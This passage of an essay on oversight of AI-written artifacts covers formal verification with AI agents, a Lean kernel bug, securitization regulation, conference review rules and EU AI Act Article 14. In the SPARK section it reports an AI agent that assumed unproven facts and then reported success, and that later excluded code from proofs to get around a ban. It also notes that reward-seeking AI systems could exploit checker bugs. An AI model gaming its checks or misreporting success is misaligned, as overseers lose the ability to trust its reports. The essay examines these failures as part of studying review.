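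In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) says that Claude wrote a billion lines of Rocq for this project. No reviewer could read that much, but none has to, because a program checks the proofs. Keles is very optimistic about formal verification but complains that people mean many different things by "formally verified". A buyer told that software is formally verified should therefore ask which properties were proved, and for which parts.

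Blockchain developers have begun to use proofs to check the systems that run smart contracts. Since early 2025, Category Labs has been verifying the parts of the Monad blockchain's software that it considers most at risk. Its *finding bugs that frontier models miss* reports that this work exposed bugs that Claude Opus 4.8 had missed and showed the developers ways to make the system faster. This is the company's own account, but it suggests that attempting a proof can improve code as well as certify it. Code that is hard to verify is often needlessly complicated, so developers attempting a proof have a reason to simplify it.

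### The part that people still have to check

*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what reviewers still have to do. Philipp supervised AI agents that wrote encryption and secure messaging software in SPARK, a programming language designed for proofs. The proof tool confirmed all 49,280 facts it had to establish, but the software still had serious defects.

| Defect | What exposed it |
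|---|---|
| The agent swapped two items in the recipe for creating encryption keys | A test connection to independently written software |
| An encoding step worked only for the smallest of several settings | Official test values for the larger settings |
| The agent told the proof tool to assume facts it could not prove, then reported success | Human review |

For most of the collection, including the code with the first two defects, the proofs showed only that the program would not hit run-time errors such as running past the end of a list. Nobody had specified the order of the items in the key recipe, so no proof covered it. Two copies of the faulty program would probably have communicated without errors, because both would have made the same swap.

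The third defect is the most worrying for human sign-off, because the agent had weakened what it was asked to prove instead of improving its solution. Philipp banned the trick, but the agent later did something similar by excluding sections of code from the proof. He could not ban exclusions completely because they are sometimes legitimate. A reviewer therefore needs to read the list of assumptions and exclusions as carefully as the specification.

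One encryption module took about six hours of supervision, while a junior developer had needed about six weeks for comparable work. Philipp estimates that human effort fell by a factor of 20 to 40, though this is based on a single comparison. The time saved on writing proofs could go into reading specifications.

Software can catch some bad specifications. *Verified but Vacuous* (2026) proposes an automatic test for whether a proof is tied to the specification at all, since an AI model can satisfy a checker by proving something irrelevant. The test requires at least one of the program's promised results to refer to a rule defined in the specification. But a rule that is true of every number would pass, and the test can't determine whether a rule expresses what the customer wanted.

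Another method is to have AI agents try to prove that the specification is wrong. *Vero* (2026) used this on 43 verified software projects and confirmed 38 defects in nine of them. Some specifications were false for the program they described, some contradicted each other, and some were impossible for any program to satisfy. Claude found 33 of the defects and OpenAI's Codex found 30, including 25 that Claude also found.

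Those figures allow a rough estimate of how many defects both agents missed. Claude found 25 of Codex's 30, or 83%. If it found the same share of all the defects, there were about 40, and both agents missed about two. The true number missed is probably higher, because AI models tend to miss the same things. The method also can't find a requirement that nobody wrote down, since a specification can be consistent and still leave something out.

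Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, conclude that the bottleneck has moved from writing proofs to writing specifications. They work for Runtime Verification, which sells help with both, but the defects in Philipp's software support their conclusion. They discuss an example from Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code. He used a couple of short prompts to have Claude describe some of Anthropic's code in formal languages, which led to 16 bug fixes. Tolmach and Klaus accept that the bugs were real but say that such a run does not yet show that the code is correct.

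People are still heavily involved when the specification is ambitious. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes how researchers used Claude Code to verify xv6, a small operating system. Their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as their paper. They found 11 bugs in xv6 and one in the processor model that their proofs relied on. Their theorems do not cover whether one program can read another's data, though many users would assume that a "verified" operating system prevents this.

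### A flaw in the checker itself

A proof is only as reliable as the kernel that checks it. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published what appeared to be a complete Lean proof that the Collatz conjecture, a claim about sequences of whole numbers, is false. Kumar had produced it with AI help, and the kernel accepted it only because of a bug. Kiran Gopinathan then reduced the trick to a short example and reported it. Lean's developers released a fix to the public code within an hour, according to the postmortem quoted in skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

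According to Lean's release notes (2026), a malicious program could have used the bug to make the kernel accept any theorem. A separate checker, nanoda, did not have this bug but had an unrelated one, which has since been fixed. Kumar showed that a single file could exploit both bugs.

A mathematician would be extremely unlikely to trigger either bug by accident, but an AI system rewarded for getting proofs accepted might find them by searching, much as Philipp's agent found a way around his proof tool. Kernel bugs are still rare, and developers can fix each one for everybody, whereas badly chosen statements are more common and someone has to check each statement separately.

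### Simpler securities after 2008

Few securities come with a specification that anyone could prove they meet, so after 2008 regulators tried to make them easier to check. The European Union's Securitisation Regulation, which has applied since January 2019, bans most *resecuritization* (putting tranches of one deal into another), including new CDO-squareds.

International banking standards allow the layers but make them expensive. They set a minimum *risk weight* for each kind of security, which determines how much of the holding a bank must fund with its own money. The minimum is 100% for a resecuritization and 15% for the safest tranches of an ordinary deal. With a basic capital requirement of 8%, a bank that buys $100 million of each needs at least $8 million of its own money for the resecuritization and $1.2 million for the ordinary deal. If the ordinary deal meets a set of tests for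 simplicity, its minimum falls to $0.8 million.

Deals that pass the EU's version of these tests earn the label "simple, transparent and standardised". The loans must be of one type, and no manager may trade them at will. The seller has to give investors at least five years of data on how similar loans performed and a model of how the deal will pay out. An independent party also has to check a sample of the loans. These conditions address several of the problems that CDO analysts described, such as managers who replaced the loans after investors had paid. The label means that investors can examine a deal, but it doesn't guarantee that the deal is safe, and the law still requires them to examine it.

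The effects of the rules are hard to measure, partly because there has not yet been another crash like the one that prompted them. Investors had stopped buying new CDOs of mortgage securities by the end of 2008, a decade before the EU's ban applied, so the ban did not cause their disappearance. European securitization also remained well below its earlier level. In June 2025 the European Commission proposed to relax the rules, including the checks required of investors, because it thought their cost was holding the market back.

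Complexity was also only part of what went wrong. In Ghent and colleagues' data, triple-A mortgage securities from simpler deals also defaulted often, so a limit on complexity would not have prevented most of the defaults. A ban on layers would have helped more with CDOs, because their ratings were far more sensitive to errors in the assumed default rate in Coval and colleagues' simulation.

Software teams can set similar limits, for instance by refusing any pull request over 400 lines. This makes each review manageable, but a developer or an agent can split one large change into ten small ones. If different people approve the ten, nobody may consider how they work together. A size limit therefore works best when one person remains responsible for the whole change.

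### Five papers and a video

Academic conferences, like software teams, have a rapidly growing volume of work to review. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has limited each author to five submissions for its 2027 meeting and requires a video with every submission in which an author explains the work. The program committee says it adopted these rules because AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them.

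Despite the cap, the conference's public list showed 1,665 submissions in November 2026, about twice the usual number. There might have been more without the cap, but a limit per author doesn't stop new authors from submitting.

The video requirement is the more interesting one because it makes the submitter do some of the work of understanding. Respondents to Rahman and colleagues' survey had complained that this work was falling on reviewers. An author who can't explain the main idea may decide not to submit the paper, so reviewers spend no time on it.

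But a good explanation is not evidence that a proof is right. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, training made an AI model's arguments for wrong answers more convincing. An author can also read out an AI-written script. Answers to ten minutes of live questions would be harder to fake, but the questions would take more of the reviewers' time, which the conference is short of.

### Limits on the loss

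When reviewers can't make an approval much more reliable, their organization can still reduce how much depends on it. In the opening section's example, 2% of approved artifacts were flawed. If every flaw lost all the money the artifact controlled, a program holding $1 billion would lose $20 million on average. Limiting the program to $10 million in payouts before someone intervenes would reduce the average loss to $200,000, even if no one understood the program any better.

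If KelpDAO's bridge had been able to release at most $10 million an hour, and somebody had stopped the theft after three hours, more than $260 million of the $292 million stolen would have been saved. Such a limit also delays honest customers, since one who wants to withdraw $50 million has to wait. It is also another setting that somebody has to choose and check, like the number of verifiers.

Software companies often use *staged release*, in which a small group of customers receives a change before everyone else. If a fault affects each customer with probability p, the chance that at least one of n customers finds it is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With 1,000 customers, the chance is about 63% for a fault that affects one in a thousand, but under 10% for one that affects one in ten thousand. This assumes that the fault affects customers independently and that they notice it.

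Staged release is much less effective against thieves. A customer who finds a fault has no reason to hide it, but a thief who finds one during a small trial can wait to exploit it until the program holds more money. Most large thefts from smart contracts involved code that had worked normally for months or years.

A third protection is to delay approved changes so that others can examine them before they take effect. A delay can also slow repairs. At Moonwell, the risk manager could not stop the liquidations because correcting the price required a five-day process.

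Developers can reduce this conflict by letting a few trusted people pause a program immediately, while any change to its rules still has to wait. Someone who steals a trusted person's key can then interrupt the program but can't take the money. A pause can still hurt borrowers who can't repay while prices move against them, so developers have to decide in advance which actions it should block.

### Sellers who keep some of the risk

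A seller who shares the losses has a reason to check the work before a reviewer sees it. Rules made after the 2008 financial crisis in the United States and the European Union require most sellers of securitized loans to keep at least 5% of the credit risk.

The rules generally let the seller keep its 5% either as a share of every tranche or as the bottom tranche, and the choice greatly affects how much it can lose. If the loans in a $500 million pool lose 4% of their value, or $20 million, a seller that kept 5% of every tranche loses $1 million, possibly less than it earned in fees, while one that kept a bottom tranche of $25 million loses the full $20 million.

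There is some evidence that the rule changed lending. In a 2020 paper, the economist Craig Furfine compared American commercial mortgages made before and after the rule took effect. Borrowers in the later deals had smaller loans relative to the value of their buildings and more income to cover the payments, which should make default less likely. They also paid markedly higher interest rates. In 2018 a US appeals court exempted from the rule managers who buy company loans on the open market for the funds they run. The court reasoned that a manager who never owned the loans can't retain their risk.

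The main weakness of this remedy is that keeping a share of the risk does little when the seller and the reviewer hold the same mistaken belief. In 2008, banks that trusted their own models lost heavily on CDO tranches they had kept.

### Making reviewers pay

Liability puts the same kind of pressure on the reviewer. Australian courts held that S&P owed a duty of care to investors it had never met. The United States attempted something similar by statute in July 2010, when the Dodd-Frank Act removed a rule that had shielded rating agencies from being sued as experts over ratings quoted in official offering documents.

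The agencies responded by refusing to let issuers quote their ratings. Other regulations required ratings in the documents for many publicly sold asset-backed securities, so new deals could not go ahead. Within days the SEC allowed issuers to leave the ratings out, and the agencies avoided the new liability. Investors and lenders depended so heavily on the agencies that the SEC could not let their refusal block new deals.

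Other parts of the act increased the agencies' exposure to lawsuits and penalties. In 2015, Valentin Dimitrov, Darius Palia and Leo Tang compared company bond ratings from before and after the act. They found no sign that the ratings had become more accurate. Agencies gave lower ratings and issued more false warnings, and their downgrades carried less information for investors. Company bonds are simpler than CDOs, so the results may differ for complex products. But the findings suggest that reviewers who fear blame can protect themselves by being more pessimistic, which takes less work than doing more analysis.

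Liability should work better when a competent reviewer could have caught the mistake with reasonable effort. The reviewers could easily have looked up a citation or calculated two years of volatility, and the threat of a penalty gives reviewers a reason to make such checks. When no reviewer can assess an artifact, the threat can only lead an honest reviewer to refuse or to charge for the risk. That may be a good outcome, because a refusal lets the buyer learn that the reviewer could not assess the artifact, which a worthless approval would have hidden.

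A company can also accept responsibility without naming a person who checked the work. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* (2026) quotes an OpenAI spokesperson as saying in August 2026 that the company took responsibility for the correctness of some earlier mathematical results. The 722 papers in October listed only "OpenAI" as their author, which Proofs and Prompts calls highly unusual in mathematics. OpenAI withdrew the three faulty papers within a day, so a company can act on such a promise, but a reader with a question about one step has no particular mathematician to ask.

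### The EU's duty of human oversight

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of *high-risk* AI systems, such as those that help choose job applicants or decide who gets a loan. The maker must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. These overseers must be able to understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, and stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to trust a machine too much. They must also be able to disregard its output or stop the system.

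Another article requires the organization using the system to give this job to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. For systems that identify people by their faces or other physical features, at least two people must usually confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

The act originally set August 2, 2026 as the start date for these duties for most high-risk systems. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest for systems used in areas such as hiring and credit, and until August 2028 at the latest for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The act does not list ordinary coding tools as high-risk, so the duties would seldom help a programmer reviewing an AI-written pull request.

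Ben Green, who studies government use of algorithms, set out the main criticism of such laws in 2022. He examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and concluded, from the available experiments, that people mostly can't provide the required oversight. He considers the policies worse than useless because an agency can cite its human overseer to justify using a faulty system, then blame the overseer if something goes wrong.

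Article 14 partly addresses this criticism. It puts the first duty on the maker, who can change the system, and it identifies automation bias as a danger. But knowing about a bias doesn't remove it. The experienced radiologists who misread many mammograms after wrong suggestions presumably knew that software makes mistakes. Article 14 also sets no minimum detection rate, so an organization could give its reviewers the required training and authority without finding out whether they notice errors.

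Green proposes that agencies be required to show that their form of oversight works before relying on it. Employers can do this for many AI-written artifacts by putting known flaws into a sample of the work, giving the people who will sign it their normal deadlines, and counting how many flaws they stop. The count would have the same limits as the experiments with planted flaws, but it would still reveal reviewers who approve almost everything. Article 14 does not require anyone to check for this.
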